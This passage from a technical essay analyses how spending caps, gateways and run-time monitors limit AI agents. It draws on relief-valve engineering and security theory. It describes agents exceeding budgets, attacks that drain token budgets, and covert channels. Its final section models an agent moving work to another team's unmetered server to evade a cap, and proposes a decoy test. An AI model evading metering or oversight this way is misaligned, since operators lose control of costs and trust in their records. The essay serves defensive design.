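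One user reported a loss of about $2,150, the largest in the catalogue. Another spent $235 in four days on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, because the feature that shortens long conversations got stuck in a loop. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) describes a larger case, in which two of a team's four research agents kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days and ran up a $47,000 bill. Developers often fixed such faults within a day or two of a report, but Khan found no case in which the fix came before any user had paid.

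### Metering after the spend

Many limits compare the cap with a record of what the agent has already spent. If that record is late, spending continues after the true total has passed the cap. For n agents that each spend r dollars a minute, with a delay of d minutes, the excess is

excess = n · r · d.

Suppose that 20 sub-agents each spend $2 a minute under a shared cap of $1,000, and that charges reach the meter 15 minutes late. Together they spend $40 a minute. When the meter shows $1,000, they have spent $1,600, $600 over the cap. With Google's delay of 10 minutes, the excess would be $400.

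A relief valve also lets pressure rise past its set pressure, but it releases more air as the pressure climbs, whereas a delayed cap stops no spending until the late figures arrive. The operator can allow for the delay by setting the cap at $400, so that the $600 spent during the delay brings the total to $1,000. Google Cloud likewise advises customers to set a cap slightly below the most they can afford. If the operator can afford less than $600, no cap is low enough, and the operator has to shorten the delay or slow the spending.

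Like valve sizing, the calculation requires a known maximum rate, but an agent may be able to raise that rate by starting more agents. If the number of sub-agents doubles every five minutes, they spend $200 in the first five minutes of the delay, $400 in the next five and $800 in the last five. The excess is then $1,400 instead of $600. A fixed limit on the number of agents or on spending per minute would prevent this, much as a speed governor limits the output of an engine-driven compressor.

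Checking the total before every request reduces the excess much more. If each of the 20 sub-agents can have only one request in progress and no request costs more than 50 cents, the excess is at most $10. Anthropic's session budgets work this way and allow at most one extra request per thread of work.

A limit on steps controls spending less effectively than a limit in dollars, because the cost of a step varies. In one of Khan's experiments, agents with only a step limit spent up to 14 times the intended amount when they used a provider whose model wrote long answers.

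### Reserving before the spend

A limit can avoid any excess by setting money aside before each request. The program estimates the highest amount that the request could cost and refuses it if that amount does not fit in the remaining budget. After the request, the program deducts the actual cost and releases the rest. Let B be the budget, S the amount already spent and P the total reserved for requests in progress. The program starts a request with estimate q only if

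S + P + q ≤ B.

If no request costs more than its estimate, total spending cannot exceed B. This depends on correct prices, accurate usage reports from the provider and a firm limit on the length of each answer. Some models also do hidden reasoning that the estimate may not include.

Reservation still fails if several agents use a shared budget carelessly, as Khan's experiment showed. Three sub-agents started at the same moment, and each made a request that cost 23 units (a unit is a thousandth of a cent). The reservation was 31 units, and the shared budget was 60 or 100 units. Khan ran each version 30 times.

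| Version | Budget | Requests allowed per run | Average spending | Runs over budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared counter without a lock | 60 | 3 | 69 | 30 |
| Shared counter with a lock, in Python | 60 | 1 | 23 | 0 |
| Shared counter with a lock, in Rust | 60 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Separate allowances, in Rust | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Separate allowances, in Rust | 100 | 3 | 69 | 0 |

Without a lock, all three sub-agents checked the counter before any had recorded its spending, and together they spent 69 units. A lock prevents this by letting only one sub-agent at a time check the budget and reserve money. Separate allowances prevent it by dividing the budget before the sub-agents start. The two versions with locks, one in Python and one in Rust, and the version with separate allowances never overspent. The Rust version used a shorter prompt that cost only one unit, so its average spending is not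 comparable with the others.

The safe versions also did less work. The budget of 60 units could have covered two requests, but the locked counter allowed only one because each request had to reserve 31 units. With separate allowances, each sub-agent had only 20 units, so none could start.

The Rust programming language adds further protection because its compiler can reject a program that copies a budget or reuses it after handing it to a sub-agent. Khan wrote three versions of the unsafe delegation code in Rust, and the compiler rejected all three. The locked Python counter was just as safe when it ran, but only if the programmer remembered to use the lock.

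In larger tests, Khan's standard method reserved about 4 to 6 times the actual cost. At 6 times, a company with 1,000 sessions a day at 50 cents each would have to set aside $3,000 a day for $500 of use. Having the provider count the tokens first brings the reservation close to the actual cost, but adds about 0.9 to 1.7 seconds to each request.

Large reservations can also stop an agent while it still has money. In a trial with a working agent framework, Khan gave an agent 40 small tasks and a 5-cent budget. The agent completed 22 tasks for 4.04 cents, and the program blocked the other 18. A task cost about 0.18 cents on average, but the program reserved roughly 1 cent for each, between five and six times as much. The remaining 0.96 cents would have paid for about five more tasks but was less than the reservation for one.

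### Agent Contracts

Ye and Tan propose a general way to describe an agent's limits before it starts work. Their contract has seven parts:

C = (I, O, S, R, T, Φ, Ψ).

I and O describe the permitted inputs and required outputs. S lists the tools and skills that the agent may use. R sets limits on resources such as tokens, searches and dollars, and T sets the time allowed. Φ defines success, and Ψ lists the conditions that end the contract. If an agent delegates work, the budgets b₁, b₂, … that it gives to others must satisfy

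Σⱼ bⱼ ≤ B,

where B is its own budget. Ye and Tan call this a conservation law. A separate monitor adds up each agent's usage after every action and halts the agent once it reaches a limit.

Ye and Tan tested delegation on 50 research topics, with three agents sharing 100,000 tokens, and reported no violations of the conservation law. But one agent used 56,000 tokens from an allowance of 40,000 before the monitor stopped it. That ratio of 1.4 is high enough for a relief valve to fail Savannah River's proof test. The monitor receives a model call's token count only after the call returns, so a single large call can exceed the limit. Correctly divided allowances therefore do not guarantee that total usage stays within budget. Ye and Tan suggest keeping 10 to 15 percent in reserve, but even 15 percent of the 100,000 tokens would not have covered this overrun of 16,000.

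In another experiment, one agent wrote programs and a second reviewed them, on 70 problems. Pairs with a contract were limited to 50,000 tokens and three rounds of revision, while pairs without one had no token limit and up to six rounds. The contract reduced average usage from 34,606 tokens to 3,461. The share of problems solved fell from 60.0 to 52.9 percent. That difference could be due to chance, but 70 problems are too few to rule out a real loss.

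The token limit probably contributed little to this saving, because average usage was far below 50,000. The agents with contracts also had fewer rounds and received regular updates on their remaining budget. The experiment is good evidence for these measures combined, but it provides little evidence of how well the hard limit works when an agent tries to exceed it.

Time limits can also reduce the quality of the work. Ye and Tan gave a model 50 logic puzzles under limits of 30, 60 and 90 seconds, and it solved 70, 76 and 86 percent respectively. With the 30-second limit, 26 percent of the attempts ran out of time. The model also used less reasoning under the shorter limits, so time was not the only cause of the difference.

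### Bounded Autonomy

Someone might try to make an agent overspend, for example by putting a lot of useless text in a document it reads. *Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence in which every model and tool call passes through a gateway outside the agent's control. Before work begins, a trusted program divides the task into fixed subtasks. The agent can plan freely within a subtask but cannot create new subtasks.

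Each subtask receives a token budget once, based on earlier normal runs, and neither restarting nor renaming it brings a second budget. The gateway reserves tokens before every call and records actual usage afterwards. At any moment, the total allowance H satisfies

H = S + P + A_subtasks + A_unassigned + A_recovery,

where S is what the agent has spent, P is what the gateway has reserved for calls in progress or not yet settled, and the three A terms are the unspent amounts in subtask budgets, in the general pool and in a separate recovery pool.

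Suppose the limit H is 100,000 tokens, with 20,000 in the recovery pool, and a subtask receives 30,000. The gateway reserves 8,000 of the subtask's tokens for a call that uses only 5,000, so the other 3,000 return to the subtask. Calls move tokens between terms but never increase the total. As long as no call uses more than the gateway reserved for it, the agent cannot use more than H.

Chen and colleagues tested the defence on customer-service tasks, such as changing an airline booking, and compared it with an agent that had the same subtasks but no token budgets. Without attacks, the two agents performed about equally well. Both completed 76 percent of the tasks with the model Qwen, while with DeepSeek the defended agent completed 86 percent and the other 83 percent. Their average token use differed by less than 2 percent.

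They then attacked the Qwen agents in three ways. At the highest intensity of each attack, the results were:

| Attack | Tokens without the defence | Tokens with the defence | Change in tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useless text in up to four tool results | 274,700 | 212,800 | Down from 57 to 43 percent |
| One very large tool result | 912,800 | About 211,000 | Down 3 percentage points |
| Repeated false error messages | 218,300 | 207,200 | Up from 43 to 48 percent |

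The defence worked best against very large results. It saved little when attackers sent false error messages, and repeated useless text kept the protected agent from completing many tasks that the unprotected agent finished. An attacker who cannot make an agent exceed its budget may still be able to use up that budget before the agent finishes.

The comparison agent had no token budget, so the test does not show how much of the saving a plain cap with reservation would have achieved. The guarantee also assumes that the attacker cannot compromise or bypass the gateway. The trusted program has to check the result of each subtask against reliable records, such as a booking database, so the approach suits standard company procedures better than open-ended research.

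### Two faults in a small budget program

A fixed limit can have faults even if its rules are simple. Sikaroudi's Concordat is a Python library of about 850 lines that offers an agent only the tools permitted at the current stage of its work. It tracks budgets for tokens, tool calls and dollars. When one agent hands work to another, the library moves part of the first agent's budget to the second so that they cannot both spend the same money.

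Version 0.0.3 accepted negative amounts. If an agent with $10 handed over −$5, the library calculated its remaining budget as 10 − (−5), or $15. It also recorded dollar spending but let an agent continue after its dollar budget ran out. Sikaroudi corrected both faults in version 0.0.4.

The fault involving negative amounts affected the premise that the limit is inaccessible to the agent, because an agent that could choose how much to hand over could have raised its own limit by choosing a negative amount. The ignored dollar budget was a reliability failure, and a proof test that spent money steadily would have revealed it at once. That test would have missed the first fault unless the tester also tried to hand over a negative amount, which few people would think to do.

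Both faults could easily occur in much shorter programs, so someone has to check even simple code, including by testing it with values that make no sense in normal use.

### What a halted agent leaves behind

The premise that a limit leaves a safe result is harder to satisfy for an agent than for a compressor, because a spending cap can stop the agent at any point. Suppose an agent is moving a passenger to a different flight. If it cancels the old booking and reaches its cap before making the new one, the passenger has no seat, even though the cap has worked. A machine may have a fallback that takes over at such a moment, but somebody has to write one for an agent.

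Stopping payment does not undo what the agent has already done, such as sending emails or placing orders. Some costs can also continue. Google Cloud's cap, for example, pauses new use of a service but leaves existing storage and computing resources running at the customer's expense. Suppose an agent has rented ten servers at $3 an hour each, and is the only program that would switch them off. If the cap stops the agent on Friday evening before it does so, and nobody notices for 60 hours, the servers cost another $1,800.

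Stopping an agent may also leave it unclear what the agent has done. If it stops after sending a payment request but before the reply arrives, sending the request again could pay the supplier twice, while assuming that the payment succeeded could leave the supplier unpaid. Zhang's system records each such action before sending it. After a crash, it marks any action without a confirmed result as unknown instead of simply repeating it, and it can look for a receipt if the outside service allows this. Chen and colleagues' gateway keeps the money for an unresolved call in reserve until it has established what happened.

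Some limits pause an agent instead of ending its work. When an agent reaches Anthropic's session budget, the session keeps its conversation and files and still accepts the results of tool calls already in progress. The work resumes if the operator raises the budget. Pausing is safe for a half-written report that can wait until Monday, but it may not be safe for a booking if the passenger needs a seat on Sunday.

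The countdown in the prompt cannot enforce a limit, but it may lead a model whose budget is running low to finish its current step and report its progress before the hard cap stops it. According to Anthropic, a budget that is clearly too small can instead lead the model to refuse the task or stop early.

Chen and colleagues reserve a fraction ρ of the token budget H for recovering interrupted work, so ordinary work can use only the remaining (1 − ρ) · H tokens. All subtasks share this recovery pool, and nothing can refill it. Otherwise, an attacker could get the agent more tokens by repeatedly interrupting it. Before a recovery attempt, the trusted program checks which actions took place so that the agent does not repeat them. It then gives the agent a fresh context without the suspicious material.

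In the tests, recovery using the pool raised the agent's task completion rate, averaged over all attack intensities, from 21 to 58 percent under repeated useless text, from 23 to 64 percent under very large results, and from 31 to 55 percent under false errors. Recovery used less than 40 percent of the pool on average under each attack.

However, the same learned model does the recovery work, so it may repeat its mistake. An operator could instead reserve part of the money for a simple fixed program, closer to a machine's fallback, that would switch off rented servers and alert a person to unfinished transactions.

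The reserve has to cover the largest commitments the agent's permissions allow. If $20 of a $100 budget is set aside for cleaning up, it pays for 40 minutes of ten servers at $3 an hour each, so the program must switch them off within that time. If the agent can rent a hundred servers, the same $20 lasts only four minutes.

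## Harm that does not pass through the measured quantity

An agent can also run up costs that its budget does not record, and neither the cap nor the money set aside for cleanup helps with those. The coverage premise excludes such cases by requiring that the harm be impossible while Q, the quantity the backstop measures, stays at or below its limit L.

### Why pressure is a good quantity to guard

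The pressure in a receiver depends on how much air it holds, how hot the air is and how much room the air has:

p = k · n · T / V,

where p is the absolute pressure, n the amount of air, T the absolute temperature, V the volume and k a constant. A welded contact increases n, and so does a second compressor that somebody connects by mistake. A fire increases T. Water that nobody drains takes up room at the bottom of the tank and reduces V. All of these raise the pressure, and the valve's disc responds to the combined result, so the designer doesn't need a complete list of causes.

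A relief valve responds to pressure, which is also what bursts the tank. In a cylindrical tank of radius r with a thin wall of thickness t, a gauge pressure p puts the wall under a tensile stress of p · r/t. The tank bursts when that stress exceeds the strength of the steel, so overfilling cannot burst a sound tank without first raising the pressure.

The pressure may still rise too fast for a valve to help. United Steelworkers' *Fatal Accident Air Compressor Overheats Resulting in a Fatality* (2024), a trade union's account, describes a plant where three large compressors were running when their cooling water failed. Two shut down because of high temperature, but the third kept running, passed 300 °F (about 150 °C) and caught fire. Within seconds, oil vapour exploded inside the receiver. Pressure burst the receiver, but an explosion raises pressure far faster than a valve sized for the compressors'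 output can release it. A limit on temperature would have acted earlier.

### Corroded tanks

A relief valve's setting assumes that the tank is as strong as its rating says. If σ is the greatest stress the steel can bear, the stress formula gives a bursting pressure of

p_burst = σ · t / r,

which falls in proportion to the thickness of the wall. Suppose that the receiver in the earlier example, rated for 11 bar, has a wall 6 millimetres thick and would burst at 44 bar when new. Once rust has thinned the wall to 1.5 millimetres, the tank bursts at 11 bar, just as the valve begins to open. At 1.1 millimetres it bursts at about 8 bar, its normal working pressure, with the valve still shut. Real corrosion is uneven, so one thin patch can be enough.

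Compressors draw in moist air, and SAFTENG's *What are the maintenance requirements for Air Receivers and their PSVs?* calls internal corrosion the main way that air receivers fail. The article, from a process-safety website, mentions a 62-year-old receiver that nobody had ever inspected or regularly drained. It failed overnight, when the building was empty. The forensic engineering blog Metroforensics (2014) describes a tank in a home workshop in Pennsylvania whose drain valve somebody had replaced with a plug. Trapped water corroded the bottom to a thickness of 0.07 inches, and the tank burst at about 100 psi, below the 140 psi at which its safety valve was set to open.

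The best-documented case of this kind is a hot-water receiver tank in a steam system. *Pressure Vessel Explosion at Loy-Lange Box Company* (US Chemical Safety Board, 2022) describes the accident, which killed four people in St. Louis in 2017. Oxygen in the water had corroded the tank's bottom from 0.25 inches thick to 0.012 inches at the thinnest point investigators measured. The bottom gave way, and the tank flew about 520 feet and fell through the roof of a neighbouring business. Investigators also found a relief valve set at 200 psi, above the tank's rating of 150 psi, which was a separate fault. But the tank normally ran at about 100 psi, so even a valve set correctly at 150 psi would probably have stayed shut.

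On the Friday before the explosion, staff noticed a leak, a warning sign that no pressure gauge could have shown. They ran the system for the rest of the day, as they had done with earlier leaks.

The accident sum needs another term for failures like these:

f_accident = f_event · PFD + f_other,

where f_other is the rate of accidents that occur without excess pressure. In the earlier example, control failures and a stuck valve together cause one accident in a thousand years. Suppose that a neglected tank also has a 1 in 500 chance each year of bursting from corrosion. The total is then 0.003 accidents a year, and a perfect valve would lower it only to 0.002.

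To reduce f_other, someone has to measure the thickness of the tank walls. In 2015 a government inspector in Canada's Northwest Territories found corrosion behind the metal identification tags on air receivers at a mine, according to WSCC's workplace safety alert *Risk of rupture on pressure vessels due to corrosion* (2015). Further tests showed thin patches on three of the receivers. The inspector asked the mine to shut down its air supply, and workers had to stay 30 metres away.

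### Tanks and pipes that the valve does not protect

A relief valve can also protect one part of a system while another part bursts. In October 2024, a sandblasting shop near Vancouver added two second-hand tanks to its compressed-air system, which the owners had found on a website that described them as auxiliary air tanks. The shop's original receiver was rated for 200 psi and had a relief valve set at 150 psi, and the compressor stopped at 125 psi. One of the added tanks had no rating plate, and neither had a relief valve.

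The manager started the compressor to fill the enlarged system for the first time. About 45 seconds later the unrated tank burst at its base and shot through the roof. The manager was kneeling two metres away, behind the original receiver, and was unhurt. *Incident Summary #II-1768624-2024*, from the provincial safety regulator Technical Safety BC, concludes that the tank was not designed or built for compressed air. Its steel was less than 3 millimetres thick, and investigators found a drawing of a very similar tank labelled as a water tank.

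Nobody had serviced the relief valve in nine years, but investigators thought that this was unlikely to have contributed. A perfect valve would have opened at 150 psi, and the compressor was meant to stop at 125. The limit suited the original receiver but not the tank beside it. When tanks share the same air, the limit has to suit the weakest:

L ≤ min(L₁, L₂, …),

where each Lᵢ is the limit for one tank. The other second-hand tank had a rating of 100 psi, so the shop's normal working pressure was already too high for it. The unrated tank had no known limit, so no setting could be shown to be safe. Technical Safety BC says that a suitable valve on that tank might have prevented the failure.

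The shop's pipework had another flaw. The system's only relief valve was on the original receiver, and air from the compressor reached that receiver through a dryer with a shut-off valve on each side. Closing either shut-off valve would have cut the compressor off from the relief valve, leaving only the compressor's own controls to limit the pressure.

Pressure can rise quickly in a short section of pipe. Ten metres of pipe 50 millimetres across hold about 20 litres. A compressor delivering 5 cubic metres of free air a minute would raise the pressure there by about 4 bar a second, taking it from 8 bar to 11 in less than a second while the receiver's relief valve was still exposed to 8 bar. The US rule against a shut-off valve between a receiver and its relief valve does not prevent this, because the closed valve is elsewhere. The isolated section needs its own relief valve.

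### An agent's total use

An AI agent resembles a system of many tanks with shut-off valves between them. Let uᵢ be the amount that the agent spends through channel i. Its total spending is

U = u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ.

A cap limits only the channels that it meters. If M is the set of metered channels, a working cap with limit L guarantees that

Σ_{i in M} uᵢ ≤ L,

and therefore only that

U ≤ L + Σ_{i not in M} uᵢ.

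The cap does not limit the last term. Suppose an operator puts a $100 cap on an agent's calls to a language model. The agent also rents a server at $12 an hour, which the operator pays for through a different account. After 60 hours the server has cost $720. If the agent has spent the full $100 on model calls, the total is $820, but the cap's record shows $100.

Air from every source collects in the receiver tank, so its pressure reflects the total. Bills, however, arrive separately from different companies on different dates, and somebody has to know an account exists before adding its charges to the total.

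A proof test would not find this fault. If a test script tried to overspend on model calls, the cap would stop it at $100 and pass the test with a perfect ratio of 1. To find the fault, the operator would have to compare the cap's record with every bill that the agent could have caused. A separate limit on the server account would bound the total at the sum of the two limits. A server lease that ended automatically after five hours would also bound the total if the agent could neither renew it nor start another, because the server could then cost no more than $60.

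### Costs that a meter can miss

Even within a metered channel, the cap may not cover the whole cost. Many language models generate hidden reasoning tokens before they answer. Providers charge for these tokens, but the usual limit on the length of an answer may not restrict them. A program that reserves money before each request uses that limit to calculate the most the request can cost, so it may reserve too little.

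Suppose a model charges $10 per million output tokens and the operator limits answers to 1,000 tokens. Ignoring the cost of the prompt, the program reserves 1 cent. If the model also produces 20,000 hidden reasoning tokens, the request costs 21 cents. An agent with 10 cents left would pass the check and finish 11 cents over budget. Khan therefore excludes such reasoning models from the guarantee that spending stays within the cap, and recommends using the provider's own controls on reasoning for them, with reservation as an extra safeguard. A cancelled answer can cause a different error, because the provider's final usage figure may never reach the program.

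An agent that delegates work can move the cost to someone else's meter. The shared budgets described earlier cover sub-agents that draw on the same allowance, but not an agent in another department that receives a request by email and spends $200 of that department's money on it. The first agent's meter records only the cost of writing the email, perhaps a cent.

An agent that uses a stranger's computer without permission may cost its operator nothing. AI developers have disclosed real cases of agents getting into other organisations' computers. A cap on the operator's spending cannot limit this harm, even if it covers every account the operator has, because the loss falls on the victim.

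A spending cap can also miss future commitments. If an agent signs a one-year contract at $50 a month, the cap may count only $50 today, although the operator now owes $600. With a budget of $100, the agent could sign two such contracts in one afternoon and commit the operator to $1,200. A payment program can avoid this by counting the full value of a contract when the agent signs it. It would then refuse even one of these contracts, and it would also have to refuse any contract with no end date, since there is no total to count.

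### Checking every access

Computer scientists faced the general problem when many users began sharing one machine. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder, sets out eight design principles for protecting data. One of them, complete mediation, requires the system to check every access to every object. For a spending limit, this means checking every charge on every account. The no-bypass condition applies the same requirement to a controller and its backstop.

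Saltzer and Schroeder also explain why a designer can rarely be sure of preventing all unauthorised use. It is a negative requirement, so proving success means showing that the designer has anticipated every possible threat. Saltzer and Schroeder warn that designers who concentrate on unbeatable mechanisms may come to trust the whole system more than it deserves. A proof that a spending cap never lets through too many charges could encourage such misplaced trust if the agent also had a company credit card that the cap did not cover.

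The set of channels can change while the agent runs. Saltzer and Schroeder ask whether there is any way a user called O'Hara could get access to a certain file. Checking O'Hara's current permissions isn't enough, because O'Hara may be able to change them, or to change who may change them. Likewise, an operator has to ask whether an agent could gain access to an account it can't use now, for example by creating a password for it.

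Smith (2012), in *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, says that complete mediation has "failed to thrive", while giving each user as little access as possible has become standard practice.

### Confining a program

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) tried to list the ways a program could pass its user's confidential data to the program's owner. Some were obvious, such as writing the data to a file the owner could read. Others, which Lampson called covert channels, used parts of the system that nobody had intended for communication. For example, a program could alternate between heavy calculation and heavy disk use, and another program on the same machine could read the pattern from changes in the machine's speed.

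A program could also leak information through its bill. A bill of up to $99.99 has 10,000 possible amounts, enough to convey any four-digit PIN, so a charge of $47.21 could stand for 4721. A $100 spending cap would allow every one of these bills because it limits the amount charged, not the information the amount conveys. Lampson's remedy was to let the customer determine the bill in advance, as with a purchase order.

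Total isolation would prevent leaks, but a program that cannot call any other program is of little use. Lampson therefore proposed a weaker rule, under which a confined program may call a program the customer does not trust only if that program is confined too. The same rule would close the gap that delegation leaves in a spending cap. An operator can apply it to sub-agents on its own computers, but usually not to an outside company or a freelancer.

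Lampson thought the number of channels through an operating system was large but finite, and that designers had to list and block every one. He doubted that any rigorous method could find them all, even in a moderately complex system. Some channels are much harder to close than others. According to lecture notes from Purdue University, Steven Lipner thought in a 1975 reply that designers could close the channels through the bill and stored files with little loss of efficiency. To remove leaks through timing, the system would have to show each program a clock that depended only on that program's own activity. Lipner was unsure that this was possible, since people also have clocks outside the system.

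Lampson suggested limiting how much information a covert channel can carry when closing it is impractical. This resembles a resource cap because it accepts some leakage and quantifies it.

### What a run-time monitor can enforce

Even a monitor that misses nothing can enforce only certain rules. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies*, considers monitors that watch a program's steps and stop it when it is about to break a policy. Such a monitor knows what the program has done so far. It does not know what the program will do next, or what it would have done in other circumstances. Schneider proves that it can enforce a policy only if three conditions hold:

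- Whether a run breaks the policy depends on that run alone, not on other runs the program might have had.
- Once a run has broken the policy, no later step can put it right.
- Every run that breaks the policy does so after a finite number of steps.

Policies that meet these conditions are called safety properties. Informally, they require that some specified bad thing never happens.

A spending cap is a safety property. If a run makes charges c₁, c₂, c₃ and so on, the policy is that

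c₁ + c₂ + … + cₖ ≤ L for every k.

Whether a run complies depends only on the charges in that run, and any overspending happens at a definite charge. A refund might later bring the total back down, but the run may end before the refund arrives, so the monitor treats passing L at any point as a breach. It needs to store only the total so far, and it blocks any charge that would take that total above L. The cap is enforceable as long as each charge reaches the monitor before it takes effect and the monitor can stop it.

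"Causes no harm elsewhere" is a different kind of policy because checking it requires comparing what happened with what would have happened if the agent had acted differently, and the monitor records only what happened. Schneider gives information flow as an example of a policy that fails for this reason. Suppose one agent always answers "yes" to an outsider's question, while another answers "yes" only if a certain customer is ill. Only the second agent's answer reveals the customer's health, but the monitor records the same "yes" in both cases.

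Harm that occurs elsewhere can also depend on events that are not among the agent's steps, such as who later downloads a file the agent published. A monitor must treat two runs alike if they look identical to it, even if only one ends badly. Wan and colleagues describe the same limit for machines whose sensors cannot tell some states apart.

The operator can replace such a policy with a stricter one that a monitor can enforce. In one of Schneider's examples, a program may not send any message after it has read a file. This rule prevents the program from sending out what it read by message, but it also stops an agent from reading a price list and then emailing a customer a quotation. Schneider points out that the stricter policy may forbid harmless runs and, in the extreme case, forbids everything.

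Adding a deadline is sometimes enough to make a policy enforceable. No monitor can enforce the rule that an agent must eventually return a rented server, because an agent that hasn't returned it could always do so later. A rule that the agent must return it within five hours is a safety property, since a breach occurs at a definite time. But halting the agent just before the deadline would leave the server running, so the monitor must also be able to switch the server off itself.

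### Channels that nobody can list in advance

The channel sum assumes that an operator knows what the channels are. That may be realistic for an agent with a fixed job. *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, an online essay by a safety researcher who previously worked at an engineering firm, argues that it won't be for the most ambitious uses of AI. Engineers at that firm knew exactly what each device was supposed to do and in what conditions, but nobody could write such a description for an AI that founds and runs an innovative company. The essay points out that the modern cloud computing business did not yet exist when Jeff Bezos started Amazon in 1994, so no specification could have covered it.

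The essay also considers giving the AI a list of prohibitions instead, but argues that a capable AI trying to get things done would find loopholes in any such list, however long. A list of channels to meter has the same weakness. An agent that can invent a line of business can presumably find new ways to borrow, trade or get other people to do its work, and each one adds a term to the sum.

This objection is strong against blocking channels one at a time, but weaker against a design that starts with no channels and adds only those the operator can meter. Saltzer and Schroeder recommend such "fail-safe defaults", under which the system refuses access unless a rule permits it. The list of permitted routes can be as short as one. For example, the agent's computer might have a single network connection, leading to a gateway that holds all the passwords and records every charge. However the agent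 tries to spend money, it has to go through that connection. A comment on the essay similarly suggests that engineers specify the outcomes they want to avoid and the conditions that make them possible. For example, they can keep a device from being struck by lightning by making sure it is never outdoors in a thunderstorm.

The essay's author doubts that success on narrow tasks carries over to wider ones, and in a reply to another comment compares this to engineering a car for a warm, dry indoor track and then driving it fast in cold rain. The comparison fits the agent's own behaviour, which may change in unfamiliar conditions. A gateway depends less on that behaviour because its limit is the same whatever the agent asks for. But the gateway must remain the only route when conditions change, and engineers have to check this again whenever they give the agent a new tool.

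Narrowing access also makes the agent less useful. Lampson accepted that a program which works when free may not work under confinement. A travel agent that can pay only through a gateway with approved airlines and hotels must turn down a guest house that takes only bank transfers. Somebody has to add each new supplier and check its charges before the agent can use it. A commenter on the essay who has worked on large cloud systems describes the same pattern with reliability, where each further improvement takes much more money than the last and a much greater sacrifice of features and speed of change. The loss is small for an agent that books flights and very large for one meant to invent new businesses, because the value of the second agent lies in doing things that nobody planned. Some owners will therefore be least willing to narrow access for the agents whose channels are hardest to list.

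The gateway can meter everything the operator pays for, but it cannot meter the harm a permitted message causes after it reaches a person or another company. Because all use passes through the gateway, the operator can reasonably claim that the agent will not cost more than $100, but would need a different argument to claim that it will do less than $100 of damage.

### Whether a tight cap encourages unmetered use

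A lower cap reduces metered spending, but it may also strengthen a learned policy's incentive to use resources the cap does not count. Suppose an agent has ten tasks, worth 10, 9, 8 and so on down to 1 point of reward, and each needs $10 of computing. The agent can run a task on its metered account or on another team's server, which its own cap does not count. The server is awkward to use, which reduces the agent's reward by 4 points per task. If its own budget cannot cover a task worth more than 4 points, an agent that maximises reward will run that task on the server.

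| Cap | Tasks on the metered account | Tasks on the other server | Recorded cost | Actual cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 10 | 0 | $100 | $100 |
| $50 | 5 | 1 | $50 | $60 |
| $20 | 2 | 4 | $20 | $60 |

Lowering the cap from $100 to $50 saves $40. Lowering it again to $20 saves nothing, because the agent moves three more tasks to the other team's server. The operator's records would still show a total saving of $80. Closing the route to the server would make the $20 cap a real limit on total cost, but would leave eight tasks undone.

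This example assumes an agent that knows about the server and gets no penalty for using it. A policy trained where no such route existed could not have learned to use it. A language-model agent might still find the route during a task by reading documentation or trying the passwords it has. No study seems to have measured how often agents switch to unmetered resources as their budgets shrink.

An operator could use a closed test environment to measure how much work an agent moves to unmetered routes when its metered use is capped. The agent would do the same tasks under several different caps, with access to a decoy server that appeared unmetered but recorded every use. If the agent used the decoy more as the cap fell, the operator would know that some of the apparent reduction in use came from moving work to the decoy. An agent that ignored the decoy might still use a different unmetered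 route, so a good result would not justify leaving the real ones open.
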